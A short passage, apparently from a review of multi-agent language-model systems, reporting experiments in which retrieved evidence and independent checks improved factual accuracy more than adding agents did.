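Outside evidence improved accuracy without more agents. In the experiments by Jamshidi and colleagues, one model with retrieved documents had a factual accuracy of 0.815, compared with 0.792 for the model alone and 0.769 for the three-agent chain. Yu and colleagues kept their teams the same size and gave retrieved evidence to a single well-chosen agent, which raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16 per cent more tokens. Giving the evidence to every agent used nearly twice as many tokens and did only slightly better on one model and worse on another.

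Wang, Wen and colleagues similarly judged, from failed runs, that most of the failures could be addressed by an independent judge that reads the unused evidence, a fixed statement of the task, or a fresh check of the agent's beliefs against the environment. They did not test these controls, all of which can be added to a single agent. The evidence therefore suggests that independent checks explain the reduction in errors, while the number of agents mainly affects how much they can cover.
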